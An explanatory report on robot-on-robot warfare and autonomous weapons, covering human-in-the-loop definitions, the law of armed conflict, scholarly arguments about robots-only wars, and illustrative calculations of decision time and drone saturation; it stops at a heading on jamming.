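# Robot-on-robot warfare and the automation of ethical decisions in combat

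## What robot-on-robot warfare means and which decisions are at stake

Robot-on-robot warfare is fighting in which uncrewed machines attack other uncrewed machines. These include boats, fixed guns that turn and aim themselves, and uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). In the air, the two small types that matter most are the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using its onboard camera and often flies straight into its target, and the interceptor drone, which is used to destroy other drones in flight.

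*Fully robotic combat* is fighting in which every combatant present on both sides is a machine, whoever controls the machines. A *mixed theatre* is an area of fighting that contains both robots and people, whether soldiers or civilians. The two can be hard to separate in practice. In Ukraine, ground and air robots already fight each other along a front that also holds soldiers and civilians. The distinction matters greatly because a mistaken shot that would only destroy costly equipment in an empty field can be an unlawful killing if a person is there.

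### Robots, remote control and autonomy

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study funded by the US Navy's research office, defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. "Thinks" here means only that the machine decides some things without an outside controller. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot under this definition, because a person controls its every move. The Predator, an American armed drone, counts as a robot because it does some of its own navigating, although people steer it most of the time and make the decisions to strike.

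The test gives odd results for small drones. An FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way to the target is closer to the toy car than to the Predator, yet people would ordinarily call it a military robot. The ordinary sense is more useful for asking who fights whom, so in this report a *remotely operated robot* is an uncrewed machine whose weapon a person fires from a distance.

Lin and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has switched the machine on, "at least in some areas of operation". This qualification matters because a vehicle can drive itself while a person controls its gun. They rejected a simpler measure based on how long a machine runs before it checks back with a human. A landmine never checks back, so it would have infinite autonomy on that measure, and they thought it incoherent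 to call an unthinking object autonomous.

The important choice for a weapon is which target to attack. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is switched on. Horowitz (2016) used much the same definition in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* and traced it to the US directive on autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), similarly describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention.

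This definition is narrower than newspaper usage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* leaves out drones as such and "fire-and-forget" bombs. If a person has already picked the target, it also leaves out loitering munitions, which can wait in the air for the right moment to strike. But the definition is far broader than the one Britain's Ministry of Defence used in 2011, which required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this seems to require a degree of self-awareness. Under the 2011 wording, a government could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons even if it owned guns that pick their own targets.

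The number of people on the battlefield is a poor guide to how many combat decisions people make. Suppose a pilot in one bunker flies an FPV drone at a ground robot, and a gunner in another bunker fires the robot's machine gun at the drone. This combat is fully robotic because only machines are in the field, but it isn't automated, because people chose each target and controlled each weapon remotely. A sentry gun that fires by itself on an infantryman has automated the decision, even though only one side is a robot.

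### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack. A person *on the loop* can stop an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. A person *out of the loop* can do neither in time.

Close-in guns, which protect ships and bases from missiles, show that the boundaries between these roles are unclear. According to Horowitz, an operator normally identifies the incoming missile or plane and fires at it. In a *saturation attack*, when more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one, the operator can activate an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires, with an override switch still available. Horowitz calls this human-supervised autonomy, which puts the operator on the loop. By contrast, the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026)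 classes one such gun, the US Navy's Phalanx, as an out-of-the-loop system, together with sentry guns and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence, because a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". Even the official American categories do not settle the matter, according to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, because many existing weapons fit several of them depending on the mode in use.

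Whether a person is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on whether they have time to intervene. The *time available* runs from detecting a threat to the last moment at which a response still works. The *time needed* is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and transmit an order. For example, a gun might have to fire within six seconds of detecting a rocket to stop it, and hold its fire until then. An operator who needs four seconds can veto a mistaken shot, but one who needs ten cannot, even with the same override switch. This is why *Warfare* treats the difference as "one of degree, rather than kind".

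Being in the loop is more clearly distinct because a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire if the person answers late, while one that is subject only to a veto does. Which default does less harm depends on who is in danger. Operators can also be in the loop in name only if they confirm whatever the screen proposes because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

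### An attack, step by step

An attack runs through five steps, and people and machines can divide them in many ways.

1. Detect. A sensor registers that something is there. This step is mostly technical, though someone has already chosen where to point the sensor.
2. Identify. The operator or the software works out what the thing is: a tank or a tractor, a person with a rifle or a person with a stick. The ethical choice is how much certainty is enough.
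3. Decide. A person or a program settles whether to attack, when, and with what. Most of the moral weight falls here, because this step sets the military gain against the harm to anyone nearby.
4. Fire. The weapon is on its way, and for some weapons there is still time to abort. Whether to do so is an ethical choice whenever the scene changes between the decision and the impact.
5. Assess. Someone, or some program, looks at the result and settles whether to strike again. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be lying wounded.

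People can make several of these choices long before the fight. A choice that a person makes beforehand and a machine later carries out is an *advance decision*. A commander who sets a gun to fire on anything above a certain speed in a certain sector has already done much of the identifying and deciding. Soldiers' *rules of engagement*, a force's own orders on when its members may fire, are similar. Lin and colleagues go further and suggest that, although American rules generally require human "eyes on target", a well-tested identification program is "arguably a proxy for human eyes", since engineers wrote it.

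An advance decision is weak because the scene can change after the person makes it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and Tan finds it unclear whether or how the commander would answer for any resulting unlawful strike.

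Diplomats have argued over the wording of these steps. An earlier UN draft described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target, and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks, records the controversy over adding "identify". The chair put the word back for 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recounts that he also added a line to address the worry that the word would narrow the definition. Under that line, a weapon still meets the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Without it, a state might have argued that its weapon was not autonomous because its operators had identified the target in advance. The wording is still provisional, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further version from June 2026.

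### What the law requires

Most of the relevant legal duties are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A robot's operator may fire on a tank but not on the school bus behind it. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

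*Proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. For example, destroying one supply robot does not justify bringing down the apartment block beside it.

The rule of *precautions in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm would be excessive. For example, a drone pilot diving at a parked ground robot must break off if a crowd gathers around it.

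A person put out of the fight by wounds, capture or surrender is *hors de combat* and protected from attack. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands to a drone's camera is no longer a target unless he does something hostile or tries to escape.

These duties apply in defence as well as offence, because the ICRC text counts both as "attacks". The people who switch on a gun that only guards a base owe civilians the same care as the people who send out a drone to hunt targets. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines.

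A contributor to a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) described the duty of precaution as continuous. It usually lasts until the attack, and sometimes continues during it, and it falls on whoever has the authority and the practical capability to act. Perhaps nobody has that capability in the last three seconds of a missile's flight. If so, the duty seems to fall more heavily on whoever set the weapon's sector, targets and limits an hour before.

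### Four situations

Which of these choices arise, and how urgent they are, depends on who is within reach of the weapons.

When robots fight with nobody nearby, a mistaken or late shot leads to lost hardware. The principle of distinction still applies to objects, since the targeted machine could belong to a farmer or a medical team. The more serious decision is the earlier judgment that the area is empty of people and will stay empty. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal to confine combat robots to "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting from which non-combatants have presumably fled. If that presumption is false, firing harms the people who could not leave. The UN draft contains a more cautious version of this idea, in which states should limit autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

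Civilians near the robots bring in proportionality. Horowitz mentions the Harpy, an Israeli missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school. Over the school, the missile would identify its target correctly and still do something terrible, because nothing in it weighs the children. Here firing endangers civilians, while waiting usually endangers only a machine and whatever ground it holds. (The exception is a hostile robot that is itself about to attack the civilians.)

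An older principle supports the same conclusion. The philosopher Michael Walzer held that fighters must actively reduce the risk to civilians, even at greater risk to themselves, for instance by moving closer to be sure of the target. It is hard to say how much risk soldiers must accept, and Lin and colleagues found no clear answer in Walzer. The question is easier for an army that sends robots, because the extra risk falls mainly on equipment.

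The pressure is the opposite for robots that defend soldiers. If the incoming object really is a missile or an attack drone, shooting it down may kill nobody, and a few seconds' delay can kill the people behind the gun. Lin and colleagues accept that for a last line of defence like Phalanx, the benefits of firing without human approval more clearly outweigh the risks. Firing endangers people under the debris and anyone the system mistakes for a threat, such as the crew of a friendly aircraft. Most of the ethical choice is therefore made in the identify step. Somebody has to set the threshold for firing before the attack, and a looser threshold shifts risk from the defended soldiers to other people.

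All four duties apply when robots attack soldiers, and the duty to protect those hors de combat is probably the hardest to honour. Horowitz writes that a human soldier might spare a lawful target who looks about to give up, but a robot would follow its order and kill him. Lin and colleagues question why machines should have to tell fighters from the wounded and the surrendered better than human soldiers do. They also report a workaround from the naval engineer John Canning, who proposed letting robots target only weapons, including hostile robots, and never the people holding them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that a machine could tell a weapon from an ice cream cone in a child's hand.

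Firing in this situation can kill someone the law protects. If the attackers wait, they may miss their chance, or the enemy soldier may kill their comrades. But attackers often choose their moment, and a robot has no life to save, so it can wait to see whether the soldier surrenders. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse here than it is for a gun defending against an incoming missile.

A single engagement can pass through several of these situations. An interceptor drone that starts its chase over an empty field may catch its target above a village. Can robots alone fight a battle, or a whole war, with no people within reach of their weapons? Where robots and people share a battlefield, when must a machine make a choice about harming people because no person can make it in time?

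## Arguments about whether a war could be fought by robots alone

The claim that robots could do all the fighting can be about a single engagement, a campaign, or a whole war. An engagement might be a drone and a ground robot attacking each other beside a road. A campaign is a series of engagements for one objective, such as control of a strait. A whole war runs from the first shot until one side gives in or the two sides settle.

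In Ukraine, machines already fight each other in single engagements, and some units have attacked human defenders without infantry. Nobody has fought a whole war with robots alone, so there are no examples to guide the analysis, as the political scientist Gartzke notes in *Blood and robots* (2019). The arguments therefore rely on theories of why wars start and stop, and on comparisons with wars that people fought.

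Whether robots alone could fight a campaign depends a lot on its objective. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, taking something by force, from coercion, hurting or threatening people until they do what the attacker wants. A mugger who demands your money is coercing you, while one who knocks you unconscious and takes it is conquering you and doesn't need your consent. On this reasoning, robots could conquer an uninhabited island or clear a sea lane of enemy robots, and the campaign would end when the loser had nothing left to send. But if a government wants its neighbour to leave an alliance, somebody on the other side has to agree to it.

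### The case for robots-only war

The main attraction of a war fought by robots alone is that fewer people would die. Lin and colleagues imagine robots taking over dangerous missions, including those on the infantry front line, so that fewer soldiers are killed. They add that robots would be free of the emotions and stress that lead some soldiers to commit war crimes.

If both sides replaced their soldiers with robots, they would lose money and equipment in battle rather than soldiers. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, thinks this would also make clashes easier to stop. A government can compensate another for a wrecked machine but not for a dead soldier, he writes, so a skirmish between machines would cause less political damage.

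Gartzke is mostly sceptical that robots alone could fight a war, but he doesn't dismiss the idea. Armies buy robots partly to keep their own people out of danger. If both sides have that motive, they share a reason to fight where few people live, and he thinks this "may be much less fanciful than it sounds".

In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro applies just war theory to robot wars. He uses Michael Walzer's version of the theory, which covers when going to war is justified and how to fight decently. In one of the paper's scenarios, according to an *H+ Magazine* article quoted on the Lifeboat Foundation's page about him, robots take over a country in a kind of revolution or civil war, and Asaro asks whether a third country would have a just cause to intervene. He concludes that under Walzer's theory the use of robot soldiers is neither "completely morally acceptable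 nor completely morally unacceptable".

When two governments send robots against each other, the robots are weapons rather than a party to the war. In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) says the theory's fundamental weakness is that it provides no definitive argument against any weapon that both sides consent to use against each other. Two governments that agreed to send only robots would have given that consent, so the theory would offer little basis for objecting to their choice of weapon, at least while bystanders stayed safe. It could still provide grounds for condemning the war itself, and Asaro insists that more ethical robots would not remedy an unjust reason for fighting.

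### Why the loser need not give in

Gartzke's main objection is that winning a battle between robots would not force the losing country to accept defeat. If two countries sent armies of remotely operated robots and one army destroyed the other, the losing country would still have its people, government and factories. It might choose to concede, but in a limited war, he writes, "the loser alone can hand victory to its adversary".

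The side that loses a battle between robots can respond by building more robots, perhaps better ones. To prevent that, the winner has to destroy or seize the factories, and if robots run the factories, even this might kill nobody. But a country that can no longer build robots can still refuse the winner's terms. The winner then has to offer a generous settlement or start hurting people.

The losing side has its own reason to attack people. Its opponent can replace destroyed machines, but by sending them it has shown that it wants to avoid casualties, and it hasn't shown that it cares enough about the dispute to bear them. Gartzke gives the example of Somalia, where the warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to pull out by killing 18 Americans.

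With no soldiers on the battlefield, the people worth attacking are somewhere else: operators at their screens, factory workers, political leaders and eventually the population at large. Asaro worries about the operators in particular. Soldiers who fight from computer terminals in air-conditioned rooms start to look like civilians, which he thinks lends credence to terrorists who claim that civilians are legitimate targets. (In law, a member of the armed forces who flies drones from an office is still a combatant.)

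Some historical cases support this argument better than others. In the 1991 Gulf War, a long and one-sided bombing campaign failed to make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, and a ground army had to drive his troops out. That fits Gartzke's claim well. He also points to the Second World War, which Britain and the United States entered hoping that bombers would spare them more trench warfare. Their crews could rarely hit military targets, so they turned to bombing cities. Modern drones are far more accurate, so a modern air force wouldn't turn to killing civilians for that reason. But it might still do so if destroying equipment didn't make the enemy yield, which Gartzke thinks was another reason the Allies bombed cities. His last example is Japan, which prepared to fight on after its industry was in ruins and surrendered only after two atomic bombs killed huge numbers of civilians. Historians still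 dispute how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed to the surrender, so this case is weaker than he suggests.

Gartzke allows that robot combat could settle some disputes. Robots have value to their owners, so a country that keeps losing them shows that it cares to some degree about the outcome, and if the stakes are small, the loser may make a modest concession and stop. He also notes that a loser should concede once it understands that the winner is willing to inflict enough harm, even if that harm never happens. A war over large stakes could therefore end without anyone dying. For example, if one side had lost its robots and the other side's were circling over its capital, the government might surrender because of the threat to its people, even though machines had done all the fighting.

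Territory is a further problem for the idea of a robot-only war because people usually live on it. Asaro observes that powerful militaries have destroyed their enemies' forces and still failed to conquer the country because they never won over the inhabitants. Gartzke expects automation to change the economics of occupation, which takes a lot of soldiers. Cheap ground robots could do much of the patrolling, which might make conquest attractive again. But robots that police a town are in a mixed theatre, with humans as well as robots, from their first patrol, even if only robots fought the battle before it.

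### Duels, games and predictable battles

A war between robot armies would be somewhat like a duel or a championship match, in which a few champions compete and everyone else abides by the result. A football team accepts defeat because a league enforces the score and because losing is bearable. In a medieval trial by combat, a court would carry out the verdict. Gartzke writes that a robot war could be final only if both sides accept "trial by robot combat". No court can make states accept the result, so the losing state would have to see accepting it as in its own interest.

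Gartzke examines the problem using a 1967 *Star Trek* episode in which two planets have replaced physical war with a computer simulation. Citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to disintegration booths. Gartzke finds the arrangement implausible because either planet would do better by cheating and keeping its citizens alive. The planets would also fight over how to set up the simulation, because the settings determine who dies.

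Gartzke uses the episode to explain what robot combat can and can't settle. In the theory of war he uses, two sides often fight because they disagree about who would win or who cares more, and they stop when the fighting has resolved the disagreement. The simulated war kills real people, so it shows how much each planet is willing to suffer, but nothing about their actual military strength. Robot combat shows who has the better forces but reveals little about resolve, because the machines are meant to make losses easier to bear. So a government that is weaker but cares more would have learned nothing that should change its mind.

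Even the information about strength may be unnecessary if the battle is predictable. The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare*, an essay by Sorin Matei, applies Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition, to very accurate machines. In its simplest form, A and B are the numbers of machines left on each side, and each machine destroys enemy machines at the same rate k:

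dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant during the battle. If 100 robots fight 80 equally good ones, that constant is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600. When the smaller force is gone, the larger one has lost 40 robots and still has √3,600 = 60.

Matei infers that the ratio of forces alone could predict the outcome of most automated wars. If so, two governments that know the size of each other's forces should settle without fighting. They would fight only if they were hiding something or had misjudged each other. Real battles also depend on surprise, terrain and jamming, which the model leaves out.

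Matei expects evenly matched forces to destroy each other. He proposes as a law that the more precise the machines are, the more devastating their owner's losses will be in a war between peers, and he thinks great powers might reject fully automated war for this reason. The equations don't quite support this law. Greater precision on both sides raises k, but k does not appear in A² − B², so the winner of a fight to the finish loses the same 40 robots at any level of accuracy, only faster. The more serious worry is that the owners would have less time to call the battle off.

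The duel comparison also assumes that both sides will limit the fighting to robots, but a side that expects to lose such a contest has strong reason to fight another way. Gartzke recalls that Britain and Germany spent heavily on battle fleets before the First World War and then kept them mostly in port. They might have saved many lives by settling their differences at sea. But the result of a naval contest looked too predictable, and the worst of the killing took place on the Western Front, where the outcome was most in doubt.

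### Would wars without casualties be easier to start?

Many critics think that even if robots could keep soldiers out of danger, this would be bad on balance because governments would go to war more readily. Sharkey argues in *Killing Made Easy* that "body-bag politics" has been a major restraint on American military action since the Vietnam War. If no bodies come home, citizens will care much less about a war abroad, except for what it costs them as taxpayers. Sauer and Schornig (2020) argue in *Killer drones* that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also make uncrewed weapons especially appealing to them, and that relying on these weapons may make democracies more war-prone in the long run. Gartzke predicts more frequent but less decisive conflicts, with rivals skirmishing almost continuously and occasionally losing control of a skirmish.

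Asaro cites the American drone campaign in Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. He thinks drones made possible a lethal presence there that would otherwise have required Pakistan's open consent, a wider war, or the risk of losing pilots and commandos. This is a good example of a lower threshold for using force, but only one side had the robots, so it is weaker evidence about two robot-armed states that could each hit back.

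Lin and colleagues reply that if it is wrong to make war more palatable, armies should also stop improving battlefield medicine and trying to reduce their own casualties. Taken to the extreme, the objection implies that armies should fight with primitive weapons and no armour, so that war would be so brutal that everyone would avoid it. Lin and colleagues call this counterintuitive at best and "dangerously foolish" at worst, particularly since other countries probably wouldn't do the same. Bogosian makes the same point about body armour and medics. He adds that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't help, because remotely operated vehicles protect soldiers just as well.

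The reply rebuts the claim that a technology is wrong simply because it reduces a side's casualties, but it doesn't show that the effect of robots would be small. Armour and medicine save some soldiers and leave the rest at risk, so a government still has to justify their deaths. Robots might remove that restraint almost completely. Lin and colleagues find "something sensible" in the idea that war must be terrible if people are to be deterred from it. The key question is whether the extra wars would kill more people than the robots save.

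Bogosian tried to estimate whether robots would raise total casualties, assuming that half of the people who die in wars are civilians. He found that they would do so only if governments counted the advantage of losing machines rather than soldiers as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thinks robots could raise or lower the total, with better results in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions. If robots replaced every soldier and civilians died at the old rate, each war would kill half as many people, so wars would have to become more than twice as common before the total rose. But Gartzke expects the rate of civilian deaths to change. If armies that can't find soldiers to attack target civilians instead, Bogosian's estimate is too optimistic.

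The evidence is thin on both sides. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* notes that critics' arguments have rested largely on anecdotes because armed drones are so new. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) describes an emerging consensus among scholars that drones lead to more conflicts, but treats their effect on escalation once a crisis has begun as a separate question. A country that uses robots might start more conflicts and still allow fewer of them to escalate.

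### Letting machines attack only weapons

Designers could also try to keep people out of the fighting by restricting what the machines may attack. Canning summed up this approach in a 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, as "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men".

Canning's motive was partly practical. An operator had to approve each use of a weapon to avoid accidental killings, so every armed robot needed a person to supervise it. Canning called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for large numbers of robots. Under his plan, a robot acting by itself could warn people holding a weapon, or drive them off by non-lethal means, before destroying the weapon. If commanders wanted to attack a person, an operator would reduce the robot's autonomy and take control of its weapon.

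Canning compared the targets to a bow, an arrow and an archer. He proposed machines that could attack the bow or the arrow but not the archer, and he argued that existing weapons had set a precedent. The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles, which are the arrows in his comparison. The Navy's CAPTOR mine ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. He also noted that anti-tank mines had caused much less international debate than anti-personnel mines.

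The submarine example shows a problem with the rule, since submarines have crews. The rule limits what a machine aims at but not whom it kills, and Canning admitted that people might still die as "a secondary consequence" of attacks on weapons. It protects people best when nobody is inside or next to the enemy's weapons, so it suits a battle between robots but does nothing to keep people out of that battle.

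Sharkey doubts that a robot could tell a weapon from a child's ice cream. He also argues that in most circumstances a machine can't pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it, and he asks what happens if the enemy puts weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick the robot into killing civilians. Recognition software has improved greatly since he wrote, which weakens the ice cream example. But better recognition doesn't solve the problem of weapons on a roof, because the robot would identify them correctly and still fire.

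Canning had considered such tricks and wanted robots to record their sensor data, much as police cars record video, so that the recordings could prove the enemy's guilt. That would help to assign blame after people had died. Lin and colleagues accept that his plan adds a layer of protection, but they think it only postpones the problem of telling targets apart if Sharkey is right about recognition.

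Under the plan, a side's leaders can also refuse to surrender after the machines have destroyed its weapons. Canning's other slogan then allows human operators to start targeting people.

### Confining robots to empty zones

Another way to protect people is to limit where the robots fight, as kill boxes and the UN draft's defined perimeters do. This can work even if the robots cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, provided the zone really is empty.

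Sharkey explains why mobile robots are harder to confine to an area than older weapons. His example of an older weapon is the BLU-108, an American munition that parachutes towards the ground and releases four warheads, which use sensors to find hot objects such as vehicles. Over a civilian area it would destroy buses and cars, but it can only reach targets within 820 feet, so whoever drops it knows roughly which area is in danger. A mobile robot's range is limited only by its fuel or battery power, and it may travel out of contact with its operators. Sharkey therefore wants governments to discuss limits on the range and actions of autonomous weapons. A combat zone for robots would need a boundary that they can't cross, even when they are chasing something or have lost their signal.

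The harder problem is keeping the enemy inside a zone empty of people. Gartzke points out that fighting stays between machines only if neither side is willing to attack anything else, and a side losing in the zone can improve its chances by striking outside it. The places easiest to keep empty, such as open sea or desert, also tend to be places where a country can bear a defeat. It could lose every robot it had sent into a desert and still hold the city the war was about.

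A zone that had no people in it at the start may not stay that way. Residents may come back for their animals and belongings, and armies may send technicians in to recover damaged robots. Once any of them enters, the zone no longer contains only robots, but the robots may still be operating under orders that assume nobody is there.

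## The argument from speed: when a person has too little time to decide

If people may be within reach of the robots' weapons, someone or something has to make the choices about harming them. The most common argument for leaving some of those choices to machines is that a person would be too slow. It runs as follows:

1. In some attacks, the time available is shorter than the time a person needs.
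2. In those attacks, a force that waits for a person to approve each shot will fire too late and lose whatever it was defending.
3. No force will accept such losses if a machine could prevent them.
4. So in those attacks, forces will let machines fire without waiting for a person.

Many writers also predict that as weapons get faster and more numerous, and enemies automate theirs, more and more attacks will be too fast for people to handle, and people will eventually drop out of most decisions in combat.

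For any particular weapon, simple arithmetic can test the first step, that a person has too little time to decide. The forecast is harder to test because it depends on what rival armies do. Neither claim settles the moral question of whether a machine may make the choice.

### From Adams to the "battlefield singularity"

*Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), published in the US Army War College's journal, gives one of the broadest versions of the argument. Adams expected new weapons to be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in an environment too complex for them to follow. Speed is only part of the problem he describes. A commander with an hour to decide might still not understand what the machines are doing, and more time wouldn't necessarily help.

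In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. Speed is one of several reasons they expect such weapons to spread. Their clearest example is a warship's automatic defence against several fast missiles at once. They think air combat may go the same way, because if an aircraft turns too quickly for a person to control it, its weapons may have to work at the same speed. But they expect real autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future, except where reaction times or the pace of fighting demand it. They also write that nobody seriously expects robots to replace people on the battlefield completely.

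*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, reports that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army foresee a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can't keep up with combat. Commanders would keep ultimate authority but not take part in individual combat decisions, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned and administered it. In an earlier essay for The Strategy Bridge, Kania cites a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui for the idea.

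That same month, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania describes how much the match impressed Chinese strategists. One of their commentaries compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The match is weak evidence about speed, because Go players take turns. AlphaGo had to wait for Lee's reply after each move, and it won by finding better moves.

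The singularity also mostly concerns a different kind of speed from the warship's. Chinese writers discuss the pace of the whole "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's description of how fighters make decisions. A headquarters that takes an hour to plan is at a disadvantage against one that takes ten minutes, but the slower headquarters' commander can still decide, unlike a sailor with a missile three seconds away. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's book on AI and military power, also uses "singularity" in the broad sense, for battle tactics that people can't keep up with.

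The idea never became agreed Chinese doctrine. Kania doubted that the PLA had a consensus about it, and she thought a rapid move to full autonomy was unlikely because Chinese leaders like to keep control at the top. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), an American analysis of 52 Chinese articles, found that most described people staying in command, while a minority predicted that speed would displace people.

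More recent articles in the PLA's official newspaper are consistent with this. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword and phrase searches to count the articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this assertion grew only from about 5% to 6%. Lim cautions that the newspaper shows what the institution authorises in print, which may differ from what officers believe. The assertion is also compatible with a gun that fires by itself, since the newspaper describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene.

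*Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) argues that it is an exaggeration to claim that humans will become obsolete in war, and notes that analysts have made similar claims before.

### How long a person has

For a single incoming weapon, it is possible to calculate the time available:

time available = (D − R) / v − w

A threat detected at distance D and closing at speed v takes (D − R) / v seconds to reach R, the last distance at which it is safe to intercept it. The defending weapon needs w of those seconds to aim, launch and reach the target, which leaves (D − R) / v − w seconds for a person to decide.

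The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

| | Slower missile | Faster missile | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 300 m/s | 900 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Detection distance | 20 km | 20 km | 300 m |
| Last safe interception distance | 2 km | 2 km | 60 m |
| Time between the two points | 60 s | 20 s | 8 s |
| Time the defending weapon needs | 15 s | 15 s | 3 s |
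| Time available | 45 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Result for a person who needs 10 s | 35 s to spare | 5 s too late | 5 s too late |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time a person has to decide from 45 seconds to 5. The interceptor still needs its 15 seconds, so the whole reduction in flight time comes out of that decision time. A slow weapon can be just as much of a problem. The drone flies at a thirtieth of the faster missile's speed, but it is small and flies low, so the defenders notice it late and again have only 5 seconds.

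Ten seconds is also an assumption. Experiments have measured how long people take, and it depends on the task. Someone who only has to recognise a familiar shape and press a button will be much quicker than someone who has to work out whether a blip is an airliner.

The formula also shows when automation makes no difference. With the missile's other inputs unchanged, a person who needs 10 seconds to decide can cope with any speed up to 720 m/s, because the missile then takes at least 25 seconds to cover 18,000 metres and the interceptor needs only 15. Above 1,200 m/s the missile covers that distance in less than 15 seconds, so even a machine that decides instantly is too late, and the defenders need a different weapon, a better sensor or a thicker wall. The argument from speed therefore applies only between those two speeds.

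This calculation allows too much time because it assumes that soldiers can identify a drone as soon as they detect it. Suppose they hear a drone at 300 metres but can't tell whose it is until it is 150 metres away. From that point it takes 3 seconds to reach the last safe distance, and their weapon needs all 3. They have 5 seconds to decide whether to shoot before they know whose drone it is, and no time to decide once they know. If the object is actually a crewed aircraft, the people aboard could die because the soldiers identified it too late.

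### Too many attackers at once

A person who has enough time for one attacker may not have enough for twenty. If 20 drones arrive over 60 seconds and each takes 10 seconds of an operator's attention, the defenders need

20 × 10 / 60 = 3.3 operators,

which means four in practice. One operator would deal with six drones and leave the other fourteen unanswered, even though any one of them alone would have been manageable.

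Four operators is also the best case, because it assumes that the drones come at regular intervals and that no two operators pick the same drone. If all 20 appeared at once and each left only 10 seconds for a decision, the defenders would need 20 operators. Attackers can try to force this by bunching their weapons. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, imagined an extreme version in which small robots that are hard to stop individually assemble into a larger weapon at the last moment.

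Some Chinese theorists now recommend overwhelming an enemy by numbers. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* analyses a March 2026 article in the PLA's newspaper about "winning by quantity" with swarms, and infers that China might emphasise cheap, mass-produced systems more. China's opponents would then have to spend more on cheap defences. They would also have a staffing problem, because a factory can double the number of drones in a swarm much faster than an army can train twice as many operators.

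Automating the decision does not help defenders who have too few guns. If a gun needs 3 seconds for each drone, it can stop at most 20 in the 60 seconds available. Against 30 drones, a perfect computer with one gun would still let 10 through.

One operator could also approve the whole group at once by ordering the guns to fire at everything that enters a certain sector during the next minute. That takes 10 seconds instead of 200, but nobody looks at the twenty objects individually. If the nineteenth is a medical helicopter, it is protected only if the software recognises it. The operator decides up to a minute in advance, so a human in the loop could approve an attack that destroys the helicopter without ever having considered it.

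The same calculation applies to an army's own robots. Armies would like one person to control several, and Kania mentions a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control multiple drones. If 20 robots each need a 10-second decision from a person in the same minute, the army needs four operators to keep up. With only one operator, the army would have a saturation problem even if the enemy did nothing to cause it.

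### When jamming cuts the link

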